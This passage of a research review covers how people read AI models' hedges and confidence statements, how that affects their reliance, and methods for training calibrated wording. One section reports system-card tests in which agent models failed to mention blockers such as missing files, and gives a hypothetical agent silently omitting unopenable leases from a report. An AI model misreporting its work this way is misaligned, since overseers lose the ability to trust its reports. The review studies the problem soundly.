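Here $b$ is general trust in the AI and $w$ is sensitivity to its stated confidence. A person who took every number at face value would have $b = 0$ and $w = 1$. At the start, participants averaged $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$, though sensitivity varied widely. A person with these averages would take a stated 30% to mean about 50%, 50% to mean about 65%, and 85% to mean about 86%. People seem to believe high confidence more readily than low confidence, at least before they have any experience with the system.

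The same equation would predict a gap of about 36 points between the 85% and 30% labels in the screenshot experiment, but the actual effect was tiny. The main difference is probably that people looking at screenshots had a whole answer to read, while those watching dots had no other information to use.

Participants' guesses improved a great deal with feedback. With an overconfident AI, they went from 55% correct in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant the AI was probably *wrong*, they went from 42% to 69%, but 44% of participants never properly learned the pattern.

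This is encouraging, but the task was far easier than learning from a chatbot. An ideal observer could have judged whether the AI's answers were right with 97% accuracy from its confidence alone, and no language model's confidence in these studies is nearly that informative. Chatbot users also often don't find out whether an answer was right. And the AI's confidence was a number with a fixed relationship to accuracy, while language models tend to use the same hedge at different levels of confidence in different subjects.

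Expertise could matter as much as practice. Steyvers and colleagues found no clear difference in AUC between participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% and those who rated it lower (0.60 and 0.58 for GPT-3.5). But almost none of the participants were specialists, and self-ratings measure knowledge less well than a test would. A property lawyer could check the model's claim about the lease against the law, much as the puzzle participants compared a described piece with the one they wanted. The lawyer's estimate might then depend very little on the hedge.

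The estimates also had few consequences for participants. Steyvers and colleagues paid a fixed amount, and the people who judged screenshots had no decision to make. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgement, but participants who saw only the answer were still right just 54% of the time, so carelessness probably doesn't fully explain why people struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones. Higher stakes could still change how closely people read and whether they look for other evidence. The property manager might give an answer a 75% chance of being right in a survey, but still spend 15 minutes checking the lease because the tenant is threatening to sue.

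## What people do after reading a hedged or confident answer

A reader who thinks a model's answer has a 75% chance of being right can still accept it, check it or reject it. Researchers call acting on the answer *reliance*. Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that reliance is a behaviour while trust is an attitude, and that people also rely on models to save time or effort. How much readers believe an answer is therefore not enough to predict what they will do with it.

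Warren and colleagues interviewed a 17-year-old who thought a chatbot's confidence could help determine "how much research I should put in myself". A hedge that helped people decide how much to check an answer would be very useful to an overseer.

### Hedges on medical answers

For *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 American online workers eight hard yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Participants could use any resources, including web searches. One group worked without AI. Three others also saw answers attributed to a fictional "AI system A". The researchers had taken these answers almost unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of them were wrong.

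One of the three groups saw only answers that began with a plain "Yes" or "No". The other two saw a hedge on half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedging was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
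|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Final answer was right | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Agreement with the AI overstates how much people rely on it, because people who never saw its answer still gave the same one 58% of the time. Seeing an unhedged answer raised agreement by about 22 percentage points, and first-person hedges reduced that increase by about 6 points. Hedges improved accuracy because of the questions the AI got wrong. On those questions, people were right 65% of the time without AI and 33% of the time after seeing an unhedged answer.

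Only the first-person group differed significantly from the plain-answer group, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in how much they wanted to use the system, not in agreement or accuracy. Comparing hedged and plain answers within each group even suggests that the impersonal wording had more effect than the first-person wording on the answer it was attached to.

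| Hedges the group saw | AI's answer | Right after a plain answer | Right after a hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | right | 92% | 89% |
| First-person | wrong | 44% | 52% |
| Impersonal | right | 95% | 83% |
| Impersonal | wrong | 33% | 48% |

The first-person group also did better on wrong answers that had no hedge (44%, against 33% in the group that saw only plain answers). Perhaps reading "I'm not sure" on half the questions made them wary of the whole system. That would fit with their wanting to use it less, and with the 21% of them who attributed the hedges to the limits of the AI itself, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. The breakdown was exploratory, though, and some of these differences could be noise.

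General wariness helps when a system is wrong half the time, but most assistants people use are right more often than that. In the impersonal group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 12 points when the answer was right and raised it by 15 points when the answer was wrong. If the same effects held for an assistant that was right 90% of the time, hedges placed at random would change accuracy by 0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 12, or about −9 points. Hedges would have to fall mostly on wrong answers to improve accuracy.

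Hedges prompted some checking. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. In the impersonal group, participants spent about 23 seconds longer on questions with hedged answers. A few participants thought the system hedged to avoid blame, which would give them no reason to check the answer.

### When there is no hedge

Most of what chatbots write has no hedge. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how people treat such statements. They showed 25 Americans hard questions about capital cities and only the opening words of a reply from an AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's…". Participants chose between relying on Marvin and looking the answer up later.

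In a study by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on an AI's answer nearly 90% of the time, whether it opened with an expression of certainty or with neither certainty nor a hedge. When it opened with a hedge, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that readers take the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty.

The 25 participants chose after seeing only a few opening words, with no answer to judge, so the exact figure won't carry over to ordinary use. The finding is compatible with Tao and colleagues' ratings of how confident sentences sound, in which a plain statement scored 78 and "I'm positive that…" scored 90. If readers want about 70% confidence before they rely on an answer, both wordings exceed that level and lead to the same choice.

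Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking it up. When Marvin was certain only about right answers and hedged only wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. (Zhou and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove spammers, which flatters these figures.)

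For another group, Marvin was certain about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants chose correctly in 76% of the miscalibrated rounds, and in only 86% of the well-calibrated ones. A third group saw Marvin hedge five right answers. They did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. A few confident mistakes seem to do more lasting damage than a few needless hedges, at least over 50 rounds of trivia. Li and Steyvers' participants, however, who also got feedback on every trial, learned to correct for an overconfident AI.

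People who respond sensibly to hedges may still dislike them. Zhou and colleagues examined paired texts in which human raters had marked the one they preferred, a kind of data developers use to train models. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the preferred ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty. Raters also preferred plain texts to ones that expressed certainty.

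Raters' bias against hedged texts is small, and part of it may be justified, because a hedged text may also contain a worse answer. But a reward model, a program that learns from such ratings to score new texts, penalized hedging much more. It gave plain openings an average of 4.0, openings that expressed certainty 0.8 and hedged openings −1.9. Raters also have different incentives from overseers, because a rater who marks down "I'm not sure" faces no consequences if the preferred answer turns out to be wrong.

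### Marking the doubtful part of an answer

A hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't show which sentence is in doubt. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of long answers, describes the user's task as locating, evaluating and responding to uncertainty. Marking uncertainty more finely should make that easier, and *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether it does.

One study adapted Kim and colleagues' experiment for 192 American graduates, again with eight medical questions and an AI that was wrong on half of them. The answers came from GPT-4o mini. A quarter of the participants saw no indication of uncertainty. Each of the others saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, a diagram that scored the main claim and each argument for or against it, or a text in which less probable words had a darker red background.

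| Shown with the answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Final answer right | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Bar for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Scores for each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |

No display made participants significantly more or less accurate. Shading individual words raised agreement with both right and wrong answers by about 6 points, possibly because most words in a fluent sentence are highly probable, so most of the text looks safe. A word's probability also reflects how predictable the wording is, and a false sentence can be very predictable.

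The argument diagram reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it clicked a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for those who saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues present this mainly as a warning that such displays steer users away from independent checks. But agreement did not rise, and accuracy was about the same, although with 48 people in each group the experiment could have missed a loss of a few points. Participants also targeted their remaining searches fairly well, checking 34% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. Searching less would be useful if it saved time, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how long they took. Participants may have spent the saved time studying the diagram.

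The three displays differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain the results. The displays also used scores and colours, so the experiment can't show how people would act if the model used "likely" in one sentence and "possibly" in the next.

### Leaving a question open

Sometimes the best response to a doubtful answer is to say "I don't know." Kim and colleagues' participants had to choose yes or no, but those in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) could always decline to answer.

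In the five experiments, 3,132 participants each answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, and used a model that got them wrong almost every time. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6% and 3%.

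The next two experiments added payment for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 3, the researchers also reminded them of these terms before every question.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI available | Right, no AI | Right, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
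| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

Payment helped a little. In Study 3, participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.3 when it wasn't. Paid participants also declined to answer more often and got more answers right. But they still declined far less often than people without AI, even though the payment rules made an answer worth giving only if it had a better than even chance of being right. This cost them money. Paid participants with AI lost about 6 cents a question on average, while those without it lost at most 3.

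Access to the AI also raised average confidence in Study 2, from 30 to 76 among unpaid participants and from 38 to 74 among paid ones. In a final experiment, participants saw the advice without asking for it, and the share of declined answers fell just as steeply, from 35% to 1% without payment and from 39% to 7% with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that the results can't reflect sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. Participants had good reason to expect a chatbot to know about films, and the researchers found that newer models answered most of these questions correctly fairly often. Following the advice was a mistake in this experiment, but it could be a reasonable habit elsewhere. The stronger finding is that participants almost never went without an answer when one was available.

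None of the five experiments varied how sure the advice sounded, so they don't show whether hedged advice such as "I'm not sure, but it may have been red" would have restored more of the missing "I don't know" answers than payment did.

### What users do in real conversations

People in experiments know that someone is studying their answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) instead examines 489,283 exchanges from two collections of chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to contribute. A language model classified each user's next message as checking (asking for a source, a reason or confirmation), challenging (disputing or correcting the answer) or accepting (carrying on without doing either).

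In the 368,644 exchanges where the user was replying to something that could be checked, they checked or challenged it 28.7% of the time. Hedges and other signs of uncertainty made little difference. After allowing for topic, model, length and position in the conversation, the ratio of checking (asking for support) to accepting (carrying on) was 1.10 times as high when an answer contained such signs, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. So if 10 users check an answer without these signs for every 100 who accept it, about 11 would check an answer with them for every 100 who accept it.

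In technical help, hedges were associated with slightly more checking (1.08) and less challenging (0.86). Perhaps a user whose code still fails is less inclined to argue with "this might be the cause" than with "this is the cause". The records aren't enough to confirm this, because the models may have hedged more on difficult problems, and difficulty would affect users' replies whatever the wording. The answers also gave users little to check against. Only 1.3% contained a web address, although 32% appeared to invoke research, experts or some other authority.

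Hedges may affect what users believe more than these small ratios suggest. Suppose someone reads that an application deadline is "probably" Friday, confirms it on the official website, and then asks the chatbot to draft a cover letter. This would be recorded as acceptance, just as if the user had never doubted the date. If the website gave a different date and the user left without replying, the answer would not be counted, because Biswas and Lin excluded answers that received no reply. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may also already believe the answer and want reassurance.

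The classifier also makes labeling errors. One reviewer agreed with 89% of a sample of its "checking" labels and 92% of a sample of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges it missed.

More detailed records show that people may visibly check an answer and still accept its errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling and pasting of 77 people using a chatbot for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers. Participants who relied on it too heavily copied and pasted more and kept going back to its text. Some of them hesitated over an error, asked a follow-up question about it, and accepted it anyway. Biswas and Lin's classifier would probably have counted that question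 as a check.

The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and between attempted and successful checks. Nearly all the studies it covers measured reliance, but few directly measured whether people doubted the answer first. When a hedge doesn't change someone's decision, a study that measures only reliance can't show whether the reader missed the hedge, ignored it, or checked the answer and failed to find the error.

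### Professional overseers

The experiments on hedges deliberately used people who didn't know the subject. Zhou and colleagues asked about obscure capitals, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded anyone with a medical job. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the wording, but it leaves out people who check such answers for a living.

The 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table include one of medical students and one of management consultants. The medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and a general warning that it can make mistakes did not change how far they followed its advice. The consultants were tested on tasks within and beyond the AI's abilities. Neither study varied probability words. The table also includes the experiments by Kim and by Zhou and their colleagues, but their participants were members of the public.

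None of these studies tests what clinicians, intelligence analysts, code reviewers or supervisors of AI agents do when a model writes "likely". In Ho and colleagues' research, Canadian intelligence analysts gave numbers for such words, which shows how they interpret the words but not whether they then check a model's claim.

Experts don't always check the claims they are able to judge. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented, and programmers who accept insecure code despite knowing enough to reject it. They suggest that skilled people are especially likely to make such mistakes when they lack the time to evaluate an answer. A professional who reviews 200 outputs a day might therefore depend on hedges more than an amateur with one question and plenty of time.

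### Obstacles that agents leave out

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as finding and editing files, and then writes a report on its work. Supervisors face a further problem because they may read only that report.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", and the earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) lists tests called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool" under deceptive interactions with users.

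Suppose the property manager asks an agent to list the early-exit clauses in 40 leases. Three files won't open. The agent lists the clauses from the other 37 and doesn't mention the three. Every sentence in the report may be true, and none contains a probability word. The manager will probably still assume the list is complete, because a human assistant who couldn't open a file would normally mention it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people in conversation draw conclusions from what the other party doesn't say.

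How reliable a silent report is depends on how often the agent mentions its problems. If an agent meets an obstacle in 20% of its tasks and mentions 90% of those obstacles, then 2% of all tasks end in a silent report that hides an obstacle, and 80% end in a silent report because nothing went wrong. The chance that a silent report hides an obstacle is therefore 0.02/0.82, or about 2%. If the agent mentions only half of its obstacles, the chance rises to 0.10/0.90, or 11%, though the report looks the same to the manager.

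Zhou and colleagues found that people rely on plain statements almost as readily as emphatic ones, which makes this kind of misreading plausible, but their participants saw only the opening words of replies to trivia questions. None of these experiments measured what supervisors infer when an agent's report leaves something out.

### The cost of needless checks

Accepting an occasional wrong answer can be reasonable, although studies of reliance tend to treat it as a failure that should be prevented. Someone who accepts only answers with a 95% chance of being right will still accept a wrong one about once in 20 times, but checking all 20 might take more time than that one error would waste. In the lease example, a check took 15 minutes and an error wasted 50, so checking saved time on average only when the chance of error was above 0.30.

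Suppose the property manager gets 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and checking a wrong answer always reveals the error. The table compares ways of deciding which answers to check.

| What the manager checks | Checks | Errors accepted | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Everything | 100 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Hedged answers, with hedges on 15 wrong and 20 right | 35 | 5 | 775 |
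| Hedged answers, with 35 hedges placed at random | 35 | 13 | 1,175 |
| Hedged answers, with hedges on 18 wrong and 60 right | 78 | 2 | 1,270 |

Informative hedges save time because 43% of the hedged answers (15 of 35) are wrong, which is above the 30% threshold. The model in the last row hedges almost every answer. Its user accepts only two errors, so a study that measured only over-reliance would rate it better than the model with informative hedges. But the manager would save time by ignoring its hedges, because only 23% of the hedged answers are wrong.

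Checks also fail. Kim and colleagues' participants without AI could search freely and still got a quarter of the questions wrong. If a check costs $C$, an error costs $L$ and a check finds an error with probability $s$, checking pays only when the chance of an error is above

$$\frac{C}{sL}$$

With $s = 0.75$, the manager's threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Better sources would lower it again by making checks quicker or more reliable, even if the model's hedges stayed the same.

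More answers are worth checking when errors have serious consequences. If a wrong answer about a lease could lead to a dispute that takes up 50 hours, a 15-minute check is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.5% (15/3,000 minutes), assuming the check always catches the error. An "almost certain" on the American intelligence scale leaves at least a 1% chance of error, so the manager should check that answer too. Hedges would then be useful mainly for deciding which answers to check first.

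## Teaching models to use words as readers understand them

An overseer can use hedges to decide which answers to check first, but only if the model hedges the doubtful answers and the overseer reads the hedges correctly. Developers want hedges to work roughly this way, but the instructions on uncertainty in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude don't attach a number to "likely" or any other probability word.

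The instructions also don't specify whether the words should match the model's internal confidence or how often it is right. Researchers have trained models for both goals.

Ordinary training data does little to teach models to hedge informatively. Ulmer and colleagues counted confidence phrases in four datasets used to teach models to follow instructions. In three of them, phrases that strengthen a claim outnumbered phrases that weaken it, though many phrases were neutral or ambiguous. Human raters also mildly dislike hedges, and models pick this up in later training on human preferences. Developers who want informative hedges therefore have to train or prompt for them.

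### Hedges from a human lexicon

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, fine-tuned three small open models, meaning that they trained the finished models further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were the models' own answers with hedges added. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, builds each example in five steps:

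1. The model answers a question, and does so ten times in all.
2. The method splits each answer into separate claims.
3. It estimates the internal confidence in a claim as the share of the other answers that don't contradict it.
4. A table converts that share into a hedge.
5. A second model works the hedge into the sentence, or a template adds a phrase such as "It is likely" at the end.

Suppose a model answers the lease question ten times, and six answers say that the tenant may leave early. Each of those six agrees with five of the other nine, for a confidence of 0.56, so it becomes "It is likely that the tenant may leave early." Each of the four opposite answers agrees with three of the other nine, for a confidence of 0.33, and gets the phrase "somewhat doubtful". This method doesn't require knowing which answer is right. Because the model trains on all ten answers, it should learn to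 hedge without changing how often it gives each one.

The table below uses the human averages that Vogel and colleagues pooled from earlier studies. The last column shows how often one fine-tuned model, OLMo2 13B, used each hedge on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts.

| Internal confidence | Hedge | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.10 | impossible | 34% |
| 0.10–0.20 | almost impossible | 20% |
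| 0.20–0.30 | unlikely | 3% |
| 0.30–0.40 | somewhat doubtful | 16% |
| 0.40–0.55 | possible | 7% |
| 0.55–0.70 | likely | 6% |
| 0.70–0.80 | quite likely | 3% |
| 0.80–0.90 | very likely | 8% |
| 0.90–1.00 | certain | 2% |

With an ordinary prompt, the three models scored 0.52 or 0.53 for faithfulness on PopQA, and an instruction to hedge raised this to 0.55 to 0.59. Fine-tuning with hedges inside the sentence raised the scores to 0.71 for Tülu3 8B, 0.79 for OLMo2 7B and 0.78 for OLMo2 13B. Putting the hedge at the end worked less well, with scores from 0.59 to 0.73. The gains carried over to two other sets of factual questions, where OLMo2 13B scored 0.76 and 0.77.

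These scores need a better reference point than the 0.5 that Eikema and colleagues use. By the formula given earlier for models that never vary their wording, a model that called every answer "about even" would score 0.75. OLMo2 13B does vary its wording, and if it picked hedges from the table at random, each equally often, it would score about 0.63, assuming each hedge means the midpoint of its range. Its actual score of 0.78 is good evidence that its hedges follow its internal confidence.

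The method also takes little compute. On a single chip, making the training data took 15 hours and fine-tuning a model took about two and a half. OLMo2 13B's accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points compared with the ordinary prompt.

It is less clear whether people would understand the result. GPT-5 scored the wording using examples based on the same table. The researchers checked its scores against 100 answers they had labelled themselves, also using the table, and found a correlation of 0.92. When they trained OLMo2 13B on a different set of hedges, they changed GPT-5's examples to match, and the score rose slightly to 0.80. They take this to suggest that the method is robust to the choice of words. It shows that a model can learn either set of hedges, but GPT-5 was given matching examples each time, which an ordinary reader wouldn't have.

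In the lease example, the fine-tuned model would write "likely" at an internal confidence of 0.60, as the table requires. A typical manager would read that as about 75% and still skip a check that was worth making. The training would correct how the model puts its confidence into words, but not how readers interpret those words.

The phrases at the ends of the table are used more strangely. The model can call an answer "certain" even when one sample in eleven contradicts it. More than half of its PopQA answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us". Someone who asked who directed the film gets a firm denial about a person they never mentioned. The model needs to convey that it doesn't know, and "I don't know" would be much clearer.

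Eikema and colleagues also acknowledge that a model trained this way can still be confidently wrong, because it learns to call a mistake "certain" if all ten samples contain it.

### Training on graded sentences

Tao and colleagues used their human ratings of hedged sentences to train a small program that scores wording, not to teach a model to write. The program makes scoring fast and nearly free. Its typical error was about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 on the same sentences, although the remaining raters roughly agreed on the sentences tested.

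The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on sentences of the same kind, which commercial models wrote at five levels of confidence. Qwen3-8B first answered each of 200 difficult factual questions ten times, and the researchers measured how much its answers to each question varied in meaning. They converted that variation into one of the five levels and paired the question with 40 sentences written at that level, for a total of 8,000 training examples.

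One possible problem with this design is that the prompt for writing the sentences supplied the correct answer, so the student learned to give that answer with a hedge based on its own uncertainty. If it had guessed ten different ages for the pianist Ken Noda at his White House performance, it would train on sentences such as "Maybe Ken Noda was 20 years old at that event", which teach it a fact along with a hedge. Eikema and colleagues avoid this by using only answers that the model produced.

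The results were mixed. The table gives the calibration error and AUC of the model's wording.

| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA: error | SimpleQA: AUC | NQ-Open: error | NQ-Open: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Instruction to hedge | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary prompt | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

On NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, fine-tuning changed the model's wording from useless to fairly informative. On SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, a one-line instruction to hedge worked better than fine-tuning, and every version remained badly overconfident. These results all come from the scoring program, so human readers influenced them only through the ratings used to train it.

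### Rewarding what the reader comes to believe

Training can also be based on how readers interpret a model's text. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if its text enables readers to make calibrated forecasts.

Suppose a reader has read a text $z$ and then faces a question $x$. The reader spreads probability over the possible answers, and $f(x,z)_y$ is the share given to answer $y$. In one version of the definition, the model is linguistically calibrated for this reader if, for every $\beta$ from 0 to 1,

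$$\Pr\bigl(Y = \arg\max_y f(x,z)_y \;\big|\; \max_y f(x,z)_y = \beta\bigr) = \beta$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer. In plain terms, when the reader gives their favourite answer a 60% chance, it turns out to be right 60% of the time. Stricter versions apply the same test to the probabilities of the other answers.

Calibration under this definition depends on the reader. The same "likely" can be calibrated for someone who takes it to mean 60% and miscalibrated for someone who takes it to mean 75%. The definition also doesn't involve the model's internal confidence. Even if a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, its readers should end up with low confidence in that answer.

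The training objective is to maximise the average of the reward

$$R = \log f(x,z)_y$$

where $y$ is now the correct answer. Like the Brier score, this is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the best expected reward comes from giving the reader the true probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 0.60 chance of being true and the model can describe it in one of two ways. If the wording leaves the reader at 0.75, the expected reward is $0.6\log 0.75 + 0.4\log 0.25 = -0.73$. If it leaves the reader at 0.60, the expected reward is $-0.67$. A model facing readers who take "likely" to mean 75% would therefore earn more by choosing a weaker phrase. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning gives a model no such incentive, because its table stays the same however people read it.

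Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, an older open model, in two stages. They first had it write several paragraphs on the same topic. A stronger commercial model merged these into one paragraph and added statements of confidence based on how often each claim appeared. They then trained Llama to write such paragraphs directly.

They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns to favour those that earn more reward. Asking people for a forecast after every attempt would have been far too slow, so they built a simulated reader from two other models. One listed the possible answers that a paragraph contained, and the other gave each answer a probability. Both had learned from a larger language model's forecasts. They took questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and turned each into a request to write a paragraph about its subject.

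Afterwards, crowdworkers read paragraphs on new trivia topics and made forecasts of their own:

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Accuracy of forecasts | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to be accurate | 60% | 0.404 |
| After learning from merged paragraphs | 57% | 0.163 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 60% | 0.116 |

This is the strongest result for any of these methods, because real people's beliefs became much better calibrated without any loss of accuracy. But the 0.404 exaggerates how gullible people are, because the researchers had told readers to ignore what they already knew, and the text expressed no doubt. It nearly equals the share of wrong answers, so the readers must have been close to 100% sure of nearly everything. Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which doesn't involve a reader.

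With a simulated reader, calibration error rose from 0.108 on trivia to 0.213 on science exam questions and 0.342 on biomedical questions written for experts. The version trained only to be accurate had much larger errors on all three (0.367, 0.439 and 0.620), but an error of 0.342 is still too large for someone deciding whether to trust a medical answer.

The model also learned to use numbers. In a paragraph about a boy who hides in a ship's apple barrel, it gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15% and *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5%. Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of its confidence statements are percentages or similarly unambiguous. Readers mostly have to find the right number in such a paragraph, so the experiment barely tests whether the model learned to use "likely" as readers understand it. The reward may even favour percentages, because they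 move readers to the intended probability more reliably than words do. Forbidding numbers while still rewarding the model based on readers' forecasts would test the wording more directly.

### Prompts instead of training

Users of commercial models usually can't retrain them, but they can change the instructions. Liu and colleagues designed MetaFaith to do this. A strong model follows a master prompt to write instructions that describe the target model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and include examples of hedges. Users then put these instructions at the start of every conversation.

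Across 10 datasets, MetaFaith raised average faithfulness by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request to hedge, and largely preserved accuracy. A further test on PopQA tested its two components separately. A range in a table cell means that scores differed depending on whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the instructions.

| Model | Simple request | Examples of hedges only | Self-awareness only | Both |
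|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

The description of self-awareness, which Liu and colleagues conclude is crucial, does help, but examples of hedges alone produced at least half of the gain for every model. No score is above the 0.75 that a model would get by calling everything "about even", so some of the improvement could come from hedging more without hedging more selectively. In Liu and Cohan's test, a similar description made models' hedges less distinct from one another, which also supports this possibility.

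People preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time. That is encouraging for developers who worry that users dislike hedges. However, a reader can prefer an answer without understanding how likely it is to be right, and the participants weren't asked to estimate this.

### Hedging like a person or following a table

All these methods need a standard for good wording. Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should imitate how people communicate uncertainty, a principle they call "anthropomimetic uncertainty". They reason that users treat chatbots somewhat like people, whether or not anyone wants them to, and will apply the habits they use with people. A model that follows human conventions would therefore be less likely to mislead them. Ulmer and colleagues stress that they don't want models to seem more human than they already do.

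Their most convincing proposal is that a model should use a consistent vocabulary, as individual people tend to do. To see whether models do this, they asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imaginary situations. In a neutral setting, most models either didn't state their confidence or stated it only in words or only in numbers. When a model played a citizen answering a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. How well the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy also changed drastically between situations.

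But this experiment is also a reason not to have models imitate how people express confidence. People hedge more when they speak to a superior, so a model that becomes more tentative when addressing a monarch is copying a human habit. An overseer wants "likely" to mean the same thing whether they are the model's boss or its pupil. The useful part of human practice is that each person uses these words consistently, and a model could do that without the tact that distorts their meaning.

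A fixed lexicon is the simplest way to get a steady vocabulary. It would give developers definitions to train towards and readers definitions to look up, as in fields that have standardised such terms, but most readers won't look anything up. Percentages avoid that problem, and most people want to receive numbers. They also seem no harder for a model to learn. Eikema and colleagues trained a version of OLMo2 13B to predict its internal confidence as a number, and it scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on three datasets, slightly above the version that used words.

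One drawback of percentages is that they make prose less fluent. Band and colleagues' model wrote a seven-sentence biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne in which six sentences express a level of confidence, three of them with a percentage. Few people would read many pages written this way. Only 19% of the methods in Ulmer and colleagues' survey of 53 papers worked probability words naturally into the answer, while 61% used numbers, largely because numbers are easier to extract and score.

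False precision, an old objection to numbers in intelligence reports, is a more serious problem when the numbers come from a language model. Listeners usually take a person's "65%" as a rounded estimate. A model's "65%" may come from an actual calculation, but that calculation may measure how often the model's own answers agree rather than how likely the answer is to be correct. Ulmer and colleagues therefore suggest that vagueness can be useful, because a vague word shows readers that the estimate is rough.

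That argument works only if readers take the vagueness as intended. Many will assume their own meaning of "likely" without noticing that the word is vague. A rounded figure with a reason, such as "about 60%, because the clause is ambiguous", would show more clearly that the estimate is rough. Ulmer and colleagues also recommend that models explain why they are uncertain. A word alone is probably fine in casual conversation, and the extra text is worth adding mainly when a decision depends on the claim.

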